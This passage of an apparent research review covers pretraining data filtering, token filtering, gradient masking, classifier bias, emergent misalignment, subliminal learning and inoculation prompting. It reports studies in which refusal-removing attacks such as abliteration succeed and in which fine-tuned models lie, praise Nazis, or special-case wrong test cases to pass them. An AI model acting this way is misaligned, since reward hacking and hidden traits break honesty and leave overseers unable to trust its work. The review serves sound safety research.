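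Both attacks broke refusals in every model, and refusals fell most in the models with reflections. Minder and colleagues suggest that better safety training may give a model a cleaner internal representation of harm, which is easier for an attacker to find and remove. Abliteration requires access to the weights, but changing the chat format requires only control over how the prompt reaches the model.

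Further training on harmless data did similar damage. After fine-tuning on 60,000 chemistry examples, the success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Adding reflections from the start of pretraining gave no clear protection. Mixing 3,000 of the original safety examples into the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2% for every model. A company adapting its own model can easily do this, but an attacker has no reason to.

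The advantage on the constitution questions and dilemmas lasted better. Models that had seen reflections from the start stayed ahead of the others after both attacks and after the chemistry training, although their scores fell. A model's judgment about which action is right can evidently outlast its habit of refusing. Refusal matters more to someone worried about misuse, because an attacker wants answers regardless of the model's moral opinions.

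### Image models that never saw unsafe pictures

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) studied image generators rather than text models. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model separately on sets of up to about 8 million captioned images, with different numbers of unsafe pictures, such as those showing violence, nudity or self-harm. Each trained model then produced 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe results.

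| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of output | After fine-tuning on safe images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5.0% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Filtering helped at every level, with no sign of the reversal in *Safety Pretraining*, possibly because these image models were not trained to refuse requests. Unsafe pictures could teach them to draw more unsafe pictures, but could not reinforce a habit of refusing that the models didn't have. On harmless prompts, about 1% of the output counted as unsafe whatever the training data, so filtering showed a benefit only under attack.

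The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output when the training set had 8 million images and 26.2% when it had 1 million. This would be expected if the model learns to match the proportions in its data.

Still, a model with no flagged images in its training data produced unsafe output about one time in six. To check whether the filter had missed too many unsafe images, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model only on images that four classifiers all rated safe, and the rate was still 13.6%. Replacing the synthetic training images with real photographs raised it to 23.1%. They conclude that the model can compose unsafe pictures from safe parts. For example, a model that has learned to draw people, knives and red paint could combine them into a violent scene.

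The conclusion depends on ruling out other explanations, and the text encoder, the component that interprets prompts, also affects the rate of unsafe output. An encoder trained to ignore unsafe concepts lowered that rate to 9.6%. The rate also depends on which classifier measures it, with the four classifiers' estimates for the filtered model ranging from 9.2% to 19.3%.

Fine-tuning on about 3,000 attractive and entirely safe images then made every model less safe. Among the models trained on large datasets, the filtered one had the largest rise in its rate of unsafe outputs, and its lead over the model trained on 1.2% unsafe images shrank from about four points to 1.3. Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning made the models better at drawing in general, including at drawing what the unsafe prompts described.

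### Why knowledge filtering lasts longer

The results on dangerous biology and on harmful text in general seem to conflict. The studies differed in the kind of harm, the breadth of the filter, the model size and the attack used, so any of these could explain the conflict.

| Study | What the filter removed | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Text on biological threats | 6.9 billion | Lost knowledge did not return after training on Wikipedia |
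| Maini and colleagues | Everything with a harm score above 0 | 1.7 billion | Compliance after mathematics rose from 38.8% to 43.8% |
| Minder and colleagues | Text with a harm score of 3 or more | 1.7 billion | No clear change in resistance to jailbreaks |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Unsafe images | 1.2 billion | Unsafe output fell from 20.6% to 16.6% |

The kind of harm best explains when filtering holds up. The best evidence comes from the image models, where the filter, the model and the attack stayed the same while the harm varied. The amount of unsafe training data strongly affected how often the models produced nudity and sexual content, but had no significant relation to how often they produced hateful images or images of self-harm. Drawing a naked body requires specific visual knowledge, while a humiliating scene can consist of ordinary people and objects. This fits O'Brien and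 colleagues' hypothesis that filtering removes precise knowledge better than general tendencies.

Deleting harmful documents can reduce what a model is able to do, or what it does unprompted, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse requests. Korbak and colleagues found that filtering reduced toxic writing, and Tice and colleagues found that removing text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices. In both cases the filter removed examples of the behavior that the test measured, whereas the refusal tests measured a skill that the models had to learn from other data.

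O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to biology questions, while Maini and colleagues counted compliance with harmful requests. The same filtered model could therefore look safer on the first test and less safe on the second.

The filter's breadth probably contributed to the poor result in *Safety Pretraining*, but the evidence is indirect. In the collection that Minder and colleagues scored, 77% of documents had a score of 0, so a filter that kept only those would discard nearly a quarter of the collection. Their own filter removed less than 5% of documents and made no clear difference. But the strictest image filter discarded another 14.7% of the images and still improved safety, so a broad filter doesn't always backfire. An experiment that varied only the text filter's threshold would show how much breadth matters.

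Inaccurate filtering alone can't explain the conflict either. The biology filter also removed many harmless documents, and it worked because it caught nearly all the dangerous ones. Wrongly removing a safety data sheet does little to weaken a biology filter. Even a filter that caught every insult on the web would not give a model examples of refusal.

Model size is a weaker explanation. Tripling the image model to 3.6 billion parameters changed its unsafe output by less than one percentage point, with or without filtering. On the moral dilemmas, the advantage of reflections over plain training grew from 2.2 points to 18.2 in the larger model, but that model was also trained on five times as much text. These experiments on refusal stop at 3 billion parameters, so models much larger than that might respond differently.

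The content of the fine-tuning data explains the conflict better than the type of attack alone, because harmless fine-tuning had opposite effects on knowledge and refusal. Wikipedia articles couldn't replace what the biology filter had removed. But a set of mathematics problems contains a thousand or more questions, each with an answer, which may teach a model to answer whatever it is asked. That would also explain why mixing a small number of refusals into the chemistry data restored the models' earlier behavior.

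The comparison still favors the refusal studies in one respect, because Maini, Sam and Minder and their colleagues used only harmless data for further training, while O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on the material that the filter had removed. The refusal studies' attack success rates therefore probably understate what someone could achieve by fine-tuning the same models on harmful answers.

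## What removal costs, and what wrong labels do

Removing harmful text has drawbacks even when the filter works. The model has fewer tokens to train on, may learn less about related subjects, and may be trained on less writing by and about some groups of people. Wrong labels make all three problems worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists filtering errors and damage to a dataset's quality among the reasons large datasets are hard to filter.

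### Fewer training tokens

In early experiments, toxicity filters reduced models' general ability. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on differently filtered versions of C4 and tested them on dozens of question-answering datasets. They also tried quality filters, which keep text that resembles sources such as books and Wikipedia.

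| Filter | Data kept | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, mildest | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity, strictest | 61% | −2.7% |
| Quality, mildest | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7% |
| Inverse toxicity (removes the least toxic text) | 92% | +1.7% |

The kind of text a filter removes matters as well as the amount. Longpre and colleagues suggest that toxicity filters may have lowered scores simply by leaving less data, but the strictest quality filter removed even more text and scores still rose slightly. Books, for example, contain strong language and erotic scenes, so a classifier rates them as unusually toxic, but they are also among the best-written text available. When the researchers removed books from another dataset, both toxic output and question-answering scores fell.

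In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) filtered C4 so strictly that only 22% of the documents remained. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on those documents predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third its size. Filtering raised the model's loss by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic. The researchers saw no sign of overfitting to the smaller dataset, so the missing kinds of text, rather than a shortage of tokens, probably caused much of the damage.

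Quality filters may also lose their advantage if a developer has enough computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on the whole sample and on five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of it. They repeated the data many times and measured the models' loss on three collections of cleaner text.

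The smallest model did better with most of the filters, however long it trained. From 330 million parameters upward, models trained on the unfiltered sample eventually beat those trained on any of the five filtered versions. With bigger samples, this took bigger models or more passes over the data. The researchers extrapolate that a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would overtake a standard filtered version at about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, so they still expect filtering to matter when computation is limited.

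Mohri and colleagues also added web documents with their words in random order to the training data. In most cases, a large model (330 million parameters) ended up better than one trained on the original sample alone. A model can still learn from scrambled text because related words stay close together, such as "France" and "Paris" in a sentence about the capital of France.

This evidence doesn't settle the question for harmful text, because the five filters removed foreign-language pages, repetitive pages and poor writing, and the tests measured how well a model predicts good prose. A model could do well on those tests and still write more abusive text. Longpre and colleagues found that quality filters did make models more toxic.

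Mohri and colleagues themselves distinguish irrelevant text from text that gives the wrong continuation. A model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn the wrong capital. Their analysis assumes that a large model predicts by a kind of vote among similar training examples. Let *p* be the share of those examples with the right continuation, and suppose a filter keeps a fraction *k*<sub>r</sub> of the right ones and *k*<sub>w</sub> of the wrong ones. The share of right continuations then becomes

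$$p' = \frac{k_r\,p}{k_r\,p + k_w\,(1-p)}.$$

Filtering helps whenever *k*<sub>w</sub> is smaller than *k*<sub>r</sub>, but it can't help much if *p* is already close to one, as it seems to be for facts. For exam questions on astronomy, a language model found an average of 2.03 documents in Common Crawl that supported the right answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. For replies to abuse, *p* may be much lower. If only 20% of them are polite, a filter that keeps 95% of the polite replies and 10% of the abusive ones raises the polite share to 70%.

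A narrow safety filter, such as the one O'Brien and colleagues used, also removes far fewer tokens. The more worrying implication of the junk experiments is that a model able to learn from scrambled documents may also learn from fragments of dangerous text that a filter missed.

### Knowledge next to the removed subject

A filter aimed at dangerous biology may also remove ordinary biology. The damage depends partly on how much text the filter removes at a time. If an article about farming contains one sentence on vaccines, a document filter must either discard the whole article or keep the sentence. Rathi and Radford showed that filtering single tokens avoids much of this loss. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous field and biology as the neighboring subject to protect.

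They labeled single tokens with a tool that splits a larger model's activations into features people can describe, such as references to health. They then trained a 224-million-parameter classifier on these labels. The classifier reads the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can be a medical or a computing term.

For models with 521 million parameters, the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all training tokens, depending on the threshold. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering reduced scores on two medical exams to about chance. It lowered biology scores slightly and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

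The 7,000-fold slowdown comes from converting a loss into an amount of computation. Let *C* be the computation used to train the filtered model and *L* its loss on medical text. Rathi and Radford used a series of unfiltered models to estimate *C*<sub>0</sub>(*L*), the computation that an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

$$\frac{C}{C_0(L)}.$$

The slowdown for the largest model with medical tokens removed was about 7,000, meaning it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation. This put it nearly 13 doublings of computation behind, compared with about five for document filtering, where the slowdown was about 30. An attacker could restore the knowledge with less than 7,000 times the original computation, since the unfiltered model acquired it in a single training run.

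Rathi and Radford also tested relearning directly by fine-tuning the models on medical papers. They compared the filtered models with one treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's representations of a subject. To match the unfiltered model, the model trained with tokens removed needed 13 times as much medical text as the RMU model, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much.

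Both kinds of filtering had a bigger effect in bigger models, because the filtered models' medical predictions improved more slowly with additional computation. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend might reverse in much larger models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists it as an open question whether models that learn more from each example will need more extensive filtering.

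When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random, the filter became considerably weaker, and the first few errors reduced the slowdown the most. A lower threshold can make up for a poor classifier, because it removes nearly all the medical text and still leaves a large model plenty of other text to learn from. But the more aggressive filters also made the models worse at everything else.

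Poor training labels affected token classifiers less than document classifiers. A token classifier trained on labels from a much smaller classifier became more accurate than the smaller one, whereas a document classifier trained the same way became less accurate. This is useful because the field lacks good labels.

Removing medical tokens also made it easier to train the models to decline medical questions, but masking the loss on those tokens made it slightly harder.

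### Steering flagged text into parameters that are later deleted

Another way to limit the damage is to confine what the model learns from flagged text to parameters that the developer later deletes, as GRAM does. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their version selective gradient masking. They reserve a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the unwanted subject, and treat three groups of text differently:

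| Text | Training |
|---|---|
| Flagged as unwanted | The whole model reads the text, but only the reserved parameters change |
| Confidently judged harmless | The model reads the text with its reserved parameters set to zero, and only the other parameters change |
| All other text | All parameters change, as in ordinary training |

The middle row teaches the model to manage without its reserved parameters. After training, the developer sets them to zero permanently.

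Shilov and colleagues tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. A weak filter removed the biology articles, which made up 3.7% of all tokens. A strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, since those contain some biology. The table shows how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss as the filtered one, so 95% means a 20-fold slowdown and 99% a 100-fold one.

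| Method | Biology | Neighboring subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative numbers mean that the filtered models improved on general subjects, because the same amount of computation went into training on fewer topics. Gradient masking removed the most biology and did less damage to neighboring subjects than the strict filter. Shilov and colleagues conclude that masking offers a better trade-off than either filter because it gives a higher biology loss at any given loss on other subjects. But a developer satisfied with a 20-fold slowdown would do better with the weak filter, which hardly affected medicine and chemistry.

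Fine-tuning restored biology knowledge in 350 steps after gradient masking or strict filtering, 325 after weak filtering and 50 after RMU.

The main advantage of gradient masking is that it limits what a model retains from harmful text nobody flagged. To measure this, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge and leaving some of it unflagged. With 20% of the Spanish unflagged, a 64-million-parameter model was trained on 144 million unflagged Spanish tokens, all of which a filter would have left in the training data. After deletion, the model's Spanish was only as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the information had leaked into the remaining parameters.

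This happens because the reserved parameters come to specialize in Spanish. When an unflagged Spanish story appears, those parameters are already the most useful for predicting it, so training changes them most. Shilov and colleagues found this pattern when they measured the size of the updates. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* found an advantage over filtering in 400-million-parameter models when half the labels were missing, and proposes the same explanation. The missing labels in both experiments were random, but a real classifier tends to miss the same kinds of text. If it never flags dangerous advice written as fiction, the reserved parameters may never learn to absorb that advice. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) used monitors that missed cases systematically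 in this way, in reinforcement learning with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Spanish is also much easier to tell apart from English than dangerous virology is from ordinary virology.

Like GRAM, gradient masking can in principle produce both a full model and a safe one from a single training run. But with the settings in the table, the model was poor at biology even before deletion, with an 85% penalty. Looser settings reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, and deletion still raised it to 88%.

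### Whose speech the filters remove

When a classifier mistakes a way of speaking for abuse, it mainly harms the people who speak that way. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, including fine-tuning on comments labeled as harmless. One method, which steered the model away from text classified as toxic, multiplied its perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups. All the treated models tended to change the subject when prompts were in African-American English.

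Xu and colleagues trace this to the labels. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minorities, so classifiers learn to associate both the dialect and mentions of minorities with abuse. The same bias affected fine-tuning, steering and output filtering, because all three relied on the same labels.

Welbl and colleagues found a similar effect from filtering pretraining data. Their unfiltered model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but filtering worsened its predictions more for text about female actors. Their strictest filter also made the automatic toxicity scores misleading. The word "gay" appeared in 30% of the filtered model's outputs that the classifier rated as toxic, and human raters judged most of the highest-scoring outputs harmless.

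These biases persist in newer tools. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) audited four pretraining filters and three guardrails on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned a person's gender or region of origin. Two of the filters were word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual terms, and the other two were trained classifiers. The guardrails were models that check the inputs and outputs of a finished system.

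| System | Transgender mentions flagged | Cisgender mentions flagged | Mentions of women flagged | Mentions of men flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual terms | 76.8% | 48.5% | 61.4% | 47.3% |
| Llama-Guard | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

The differences between regions were even larger. Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, compared with 26.2% for other regions.

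These percentages cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they don't show what share of all sentences about a group a developer would lose. The selection may also exaggerate some gaps. For example, the list of sexual terms had flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences in the sample, and the guardrails may have reacted to the same words. The slur list, however, flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones.

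Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences the filters had flagged. That figure would probably be lower in a random sample, because the researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed. One sentence the students wanted to keep described a drag queen character in a film, who was apparently based on the activist Sylvia Rivera. Another, which one of the classifiers had flagged, explained how doctors examine warts.

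The filters also missed a lot of harmful text. All four let through an advertisement for cannabis sweets that one annotator saw as an invitation to use drugs. Of the sentences that no filter had flagged, MD-Judge classified 2,948 as toxic or demeaning, although three of the filters were designed to catch such language.

Better classifiers can correct only some of these errors, because people also disagree about what to remove. An annotator wanted to remove one advertisement for sexual services because it objectified sex workers, but another seemed worth keeping because removing it could leave sex workers unrepresented. The two student annotators agreed on 85% of their decisions, but they can't represent the range of opinion on such questions.

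### Label errors under each treatment

When the classifier wrongly flags a harmless example, filtering discards it, while a penalty trains the model against it, as the red-light example showed. The table shows what the other treatments do with such an example.

| Treatment | Harmful example that the classifier misses | Harmless example that it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Teaches the harm at full weight | Teaches nothing |
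| Downweighting | Teaches the harm at full weight | Still teaches a little |
| Unlikelihood penalty | Teaches the harm, though penalties on similar examples may offset it | Trains the model against harmless behavior |
| Conditional training | Teaches the harm under the good label | Teaches harmless behavior under the bad label |
| Gradient masking | Mostly goes into the reserved parameters, if it resembles flagged text | The developer deletes most of what it taught |

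When a classifier wrongly flags one group's posts more often than others, filtering and downweighting both reduce that group's share of the data. Suppose 1,000 harmless posts include 100 in a minority dialect, and the classifier wrongly flags 40% of those but only 5% of the rest. Filtering leaves 60 dialect posts and 855 others, so the dialect's share falls from 10% to 6.6%. Keeping the flagged posts at a weight of 0.2 gives a share of 7.3%, which is only slightly better.

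Now suppose a user writes in the dialect, and all 100 dialect posts continue in it. After filtering or downweighting, every example the model learns from still continues in the dialect, so the model gets less training on the dialect but isn't trained to switch out of it. With a full-strength penalty, 60 posts train it to continue in the dialect and 40 train it not to. If the model were a lookup table, its chance of continuing in the dialect would fall to 60%.

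Conditional training keeps all the posts, but the bad label covers 40 harmless dialect posts and 45 other harmless posts, so dialect makes up 47% of the harmless text under that label, compared with 6.6% under the good one. The model could learn that the dialect is a sign of bad text, and a developer who always asks for good text would then get less of the dialect. Xu and colleagues predicted that models conditioned on labels would show the same kind of bias as the methods they tested.

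Gradient masking has its clearest advantage with hazardous knowledge, where missed cases matter most. Shilov and colleagues varied the classifier's accuracy in the bilingual experiment. When the classifier caught between 40% and 80% of the Spanish text, gradient masking removed much more of the model's Spanish than filtering did. When the classifier caught all of it, filtering worked just as well and usually did less damage to the model's English.

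False positives matter more when filtering abusive language than when filtering biology. O'Brien and colleagues could safely remove more than they needed to because the text they lost was mostly technical and other scientific documents could replace it. A toxicity filter with an equally low threshold would remove many harmless posts by people whose speech the classifier misclassifies, and more text from other writers wouldn't replace those posts. A developer can reduce this loss by checking error rates for each dialect and group before choosing a threshold, and by removing single sentences or tokens instead of whole documents.

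## Filtering or labeling when fine-tuning on mixed data

A pretraining set is so large that a developer can usually replace whatever a filter removes. But fine-tuning often uses only a few thousand examples, and a single example may teach both something useful and something harmful. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a code sample that is well documented but contains a security flaw. Deleting the sample to keep the model from learning the flaw also removes the good documentation.

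A small set of narrowly bad examples can also change how a model behaves in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave dangerous medical advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. According to Dubiński and colleagues, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task.

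Training examples can cause emergent misalignment without being harmful. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced it by training GPT-4.1 on examples expressing unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. A filter for harmful content would have kept both datasets.

### What a filter can miss

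Removing bad examples works well when a developer can identify them and has good ones to use instead. Models trained on secure rather than insecure answers to the same coding requests gave almost no misaligned answers, even when Dubiński and colleagues made the prompts resemble the training data. Diluting the insecure code with harmless conversations, or training on good conversations afterwards, only hid the misalignment. After training on 10,000 good conversations, GPT-4o looked safe on ordinary questions but still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when the prompt asked for answers formatted as code.

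However, a filter can only remove what someone recognizes as bad, and some traits pass through examples that look clean. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered one such case, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) used nearly the same design in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They kept only answers that consisted entirely of correctly formatted numbers. Then they fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of these answers and asked it questions such as what its favorite animal was.

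The strength of the effect depended on the system prompt, the general instruction that opens a conversation. With the student's default system prompt and a teacher that loved wolves, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%. When both training and testing used a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT, the share reached 97.9%. The effect mostly disappeared when the system prompts in training and testing differed. It also depended heavily on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the weights instead of the weights themselves. With the default prompt and the largest add-on, the share was only 10.3%, and the effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. They call the effect a fragile artifact of these settings. But Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't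 disclose how it fine-tunes those models, so the title may be an overstatement.

Subliminal learning usually requires a teacher and student built from the same model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions recent evidence of transfer between different models when the questions cover many subjects. The risk is therefore mainly for developers who fine-tune on text from a related model, and is much smaller for those who use human writing.

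Loss masking may work better here than filtering. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes how Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer of a teacher's trait to a few positions in the data, where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Masking those tokens mostly prevented the transfer, but to find them, a developer has to know what a teacher with another trait would have written.

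Some training involves no teacher text to filter. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model learned only from its own answers, scored by a judge model, and still picked up the judge's hidden preference. The researchers detected no transfer when the judge had the same preference but was built on a different model.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) showed that a filter can also fail when the signal is partly readable. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with one wrong test case, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one. A system prompt encouraged it to do this, and it did 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest solutions and checked them by hand. They then fine-tuned the model on these 146 examples without the system prompt.

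On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than the baseline, although every solution in its training data was honest. The filter had checked only the final code, and the likely cause is the reasoning that came before it. Half of these reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that a test case was wrong.

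The same examples had mixed effects on other OpenAI models, increasing cheating in GPT-4o and reducing it in GPT-4.1, which already cheated a lot. Every model still cheated more than it did after training on the same examples with the original system prompt left in. Azarbal and colleagues conclude that the effect is not purely subliminal. They tested only one kind of task and didn't try training on the code without the reasoning, a test that would show more directly where the trait came from.

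### Asking for the bad behavior during training

In inoculation prompting, the developer puts an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior, such as cheating, in front of the training examples, then drops the instruction when the model goes into use. Two 2025 papers called *Inoculation Prompting* introduced the method, one by Tan and colleagues in October and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues.

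The usual explanation is that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so the model has less to learn from it. Ordinary training raises the logit of each token in the training data with a force of 1 − π, where π is the probability the model gives that token. Suppose a model normally answers in English, but the training answers are in Spanish. If the model gives the first Spanish word a 1% chance, the force is 0.99. An instruction to speak Spanish might raise that chance to 95%, which reduces the force to 0.05. Training still pushes with nearly full force on traits the instruction doesn't mention, such as writing in capital letters.

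Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers that were all in capitalized Spanish, so a filter for Spanish would have deleted the whole dataset. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When they included an instruction to use capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

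In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without inoculation, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers put the inoculation instruction in front of only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French. A filter could have deleted the Spanish half instead, so labeling has no obvious advantage here.

A general instruction describing the model as malicious almost eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by three datasets, including the one on unpopular tastes. The models still showed the narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code, perhaps because the instruction described only the broader malice. A developer who wanted secure code would still have to deal with the insecure examples.

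The meaning of the instruction matters, since a similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the flaws in the code had no protective effect. Tan and colleagues also trained a model to speak Spanish whenever the system prompt called it Bob. In later training, calling it Bob protected it from learning Spanish about as well as a direct instruction did. The protection was weaker in the corresponding test with capital letters and the name Alice.

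Wichers and colleagues tested inoculation on four tasks in which the training data taught a useful skill along with an unwanted trait.

| Skill | Unwanted trait | Result with inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing Python code | Passing only the test shown | Two of four instructions made the model better than before training, although every example cheated |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Giving high ratings whenever a review mentions ambiance | The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data |
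| Finding common divisors | Agreeing with wrong answers | Most instructions telling the model that the user was right reduced it, with a small loss of accuracy |
| Writing persuasive replies | Harassment | Four of five instructions worked better than a safety instruction added only after training |

The method can be sensitive to wording. In the divisor task, changing a single verb made one instruction much less effective. Wichers and colleagues suggest trying several instructions on the original model and choosing the one that brings out the most bad behavior. The correlation between how much bad behavior an instruction brought out and how well it later protected the model ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

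This advice failed for the coding model in the table, because none of the instructions made it cheat before training. Inoculation still worked, which is hard to explain if inoculation depends only on the model already following the instruction. Safety training may cause a similar problem. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that instructions asking for harmful behavior often failed to produce it, possibly because the model refused.

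Inoculation also requires the developer to know what the trait is, but it doesn't require labels for individual examples. Using it on clean data caused no significant loss of performance on the four tasks. It did weaken general instruction-following after training on the Reddit replies. It also made two of the six models more likely to show the bad behavior when someone asked for it.

### Preventative steering

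Preventative steering uses a change to the model's activations instead of an instruction. The researcher averages the activations for answers that show a trait, subtracts the average for answers that show its opposite, and gets a direction *v*. During training, the activations *h* at one layer become

$$\tilde h = h + \varepsilon v,$$

where ε sets the strength. After training, the researcher removes the addition. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, compared this with inoculation by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers with an "evil" personality.

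To compare the two methods at similar strengths, they also trained on evil answers written in capitals and measured how much of the harmless capitalization the model still learned. A judge model scored evil behavior from 0 to 100. In the last row, a positive number means training pushes the model's activations toward the trait.

| Measure | No protection | Inoculation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
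| Evil score after moderately evil data | 34.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Evil score after intensely evil data | 91.7 | 31.6 | 33.3 |
| Capitalization learned | 99.4% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| Loss on evil examples, before training | 3.70 | 3.36 | 3.97 |
| Push along the trait direction | 0.0122 | 0.0023 | −0.0214 |

The two methods protect about equally well here, but they seem to do so differently. Inoculation lowers the loss, as the usual explanation predicts. Steering at this strength raises it. Because steering adds ε*v* at every position *t*, the chain rule gives

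$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon} = \sum_t \nabla_{h_t} L \cdot v.$$

The loss is lowest where this sum is zero, which in the experiment was near ε = 0.75. Training still pushes the model toward the trait at lower strengths, but pushes it away at higher ones because the vector then supplies more of the trait than the examples contain. Grant and colleagues used ε = 2.

This difference matters when a model already has the trait. On a model first trained to be intensely evil, continued training with steering gave a score 61 points lower than without it. Inoculation changed the score by only 0.7 points. These tests drew each training prompt from a set of three instructions. A single fixed instruction did better, but still much worse than steering. On a moderately evil model, single instructions lowered the score by 4.8 points and steering lowered it by 28.2.

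To test whether the direction of the push affects what the model learns, the researchers forced the push to point away from the trait throughout one pass over the evil data. The model's evil score was then 0.5, compared with 90.0 after normal training. But removing the push altogether barely affected inoculation's protection and only partly weakened steering's, so the push doesn't fully explain how either method works.

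Grant and colleagues also tested whether any distinctive prompt would suppress the trait, since a model might learn to be evil only when that prompt is present. Random sentences and neutral instructions left at least 95% of the trait intact, so the content of the instruction matters. But most of the evil behavior that remained after inoculation disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from training, so the model had tied some of the trait to its training context.

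### How the trait comes back

If a model has learned to associate a trait with its training instruction, similar text may bring the trait back. Dubiński and colleagues found this in GPT-4.1 models inoculated while learning to write insecure code. The models behaved well without a system prompt, but up to 31% of their answers were misaligned with some system prompts. Ordinary requests for honesty were among the prompts that triggered misaligned answers, though they did not do so in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

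Another experiment mixed 90 answers written from Hitler's point of view with 3,000 harmless examples. Without inoculation, the models claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time in a test that used the same answer format as the 90 examples. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time. But when the researchers restored the training instruction, the rate was close to 100% in the models where inoculation had worked, so the label made the trait easier to elicit.

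Instructions that only resembled the original, including some with the opposite meaning, could also bring the persona back. Results varied widely between training runs. With a different training instruction, the persona returned only when the wording was very similar, so the amount of leakage is hard to predict.

Inoculation may leave less misalignment behind when training is closer to commercial practice. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using answers written either by GPT-4.1 itself or by another model. When the training instruction was restored, 11.6% of its answers to other questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on the other model's. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% with reasoning and 18.4% in an earlier test without it, though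 it was 6.3% after training on answers from which the researchers had removed the reasoning.

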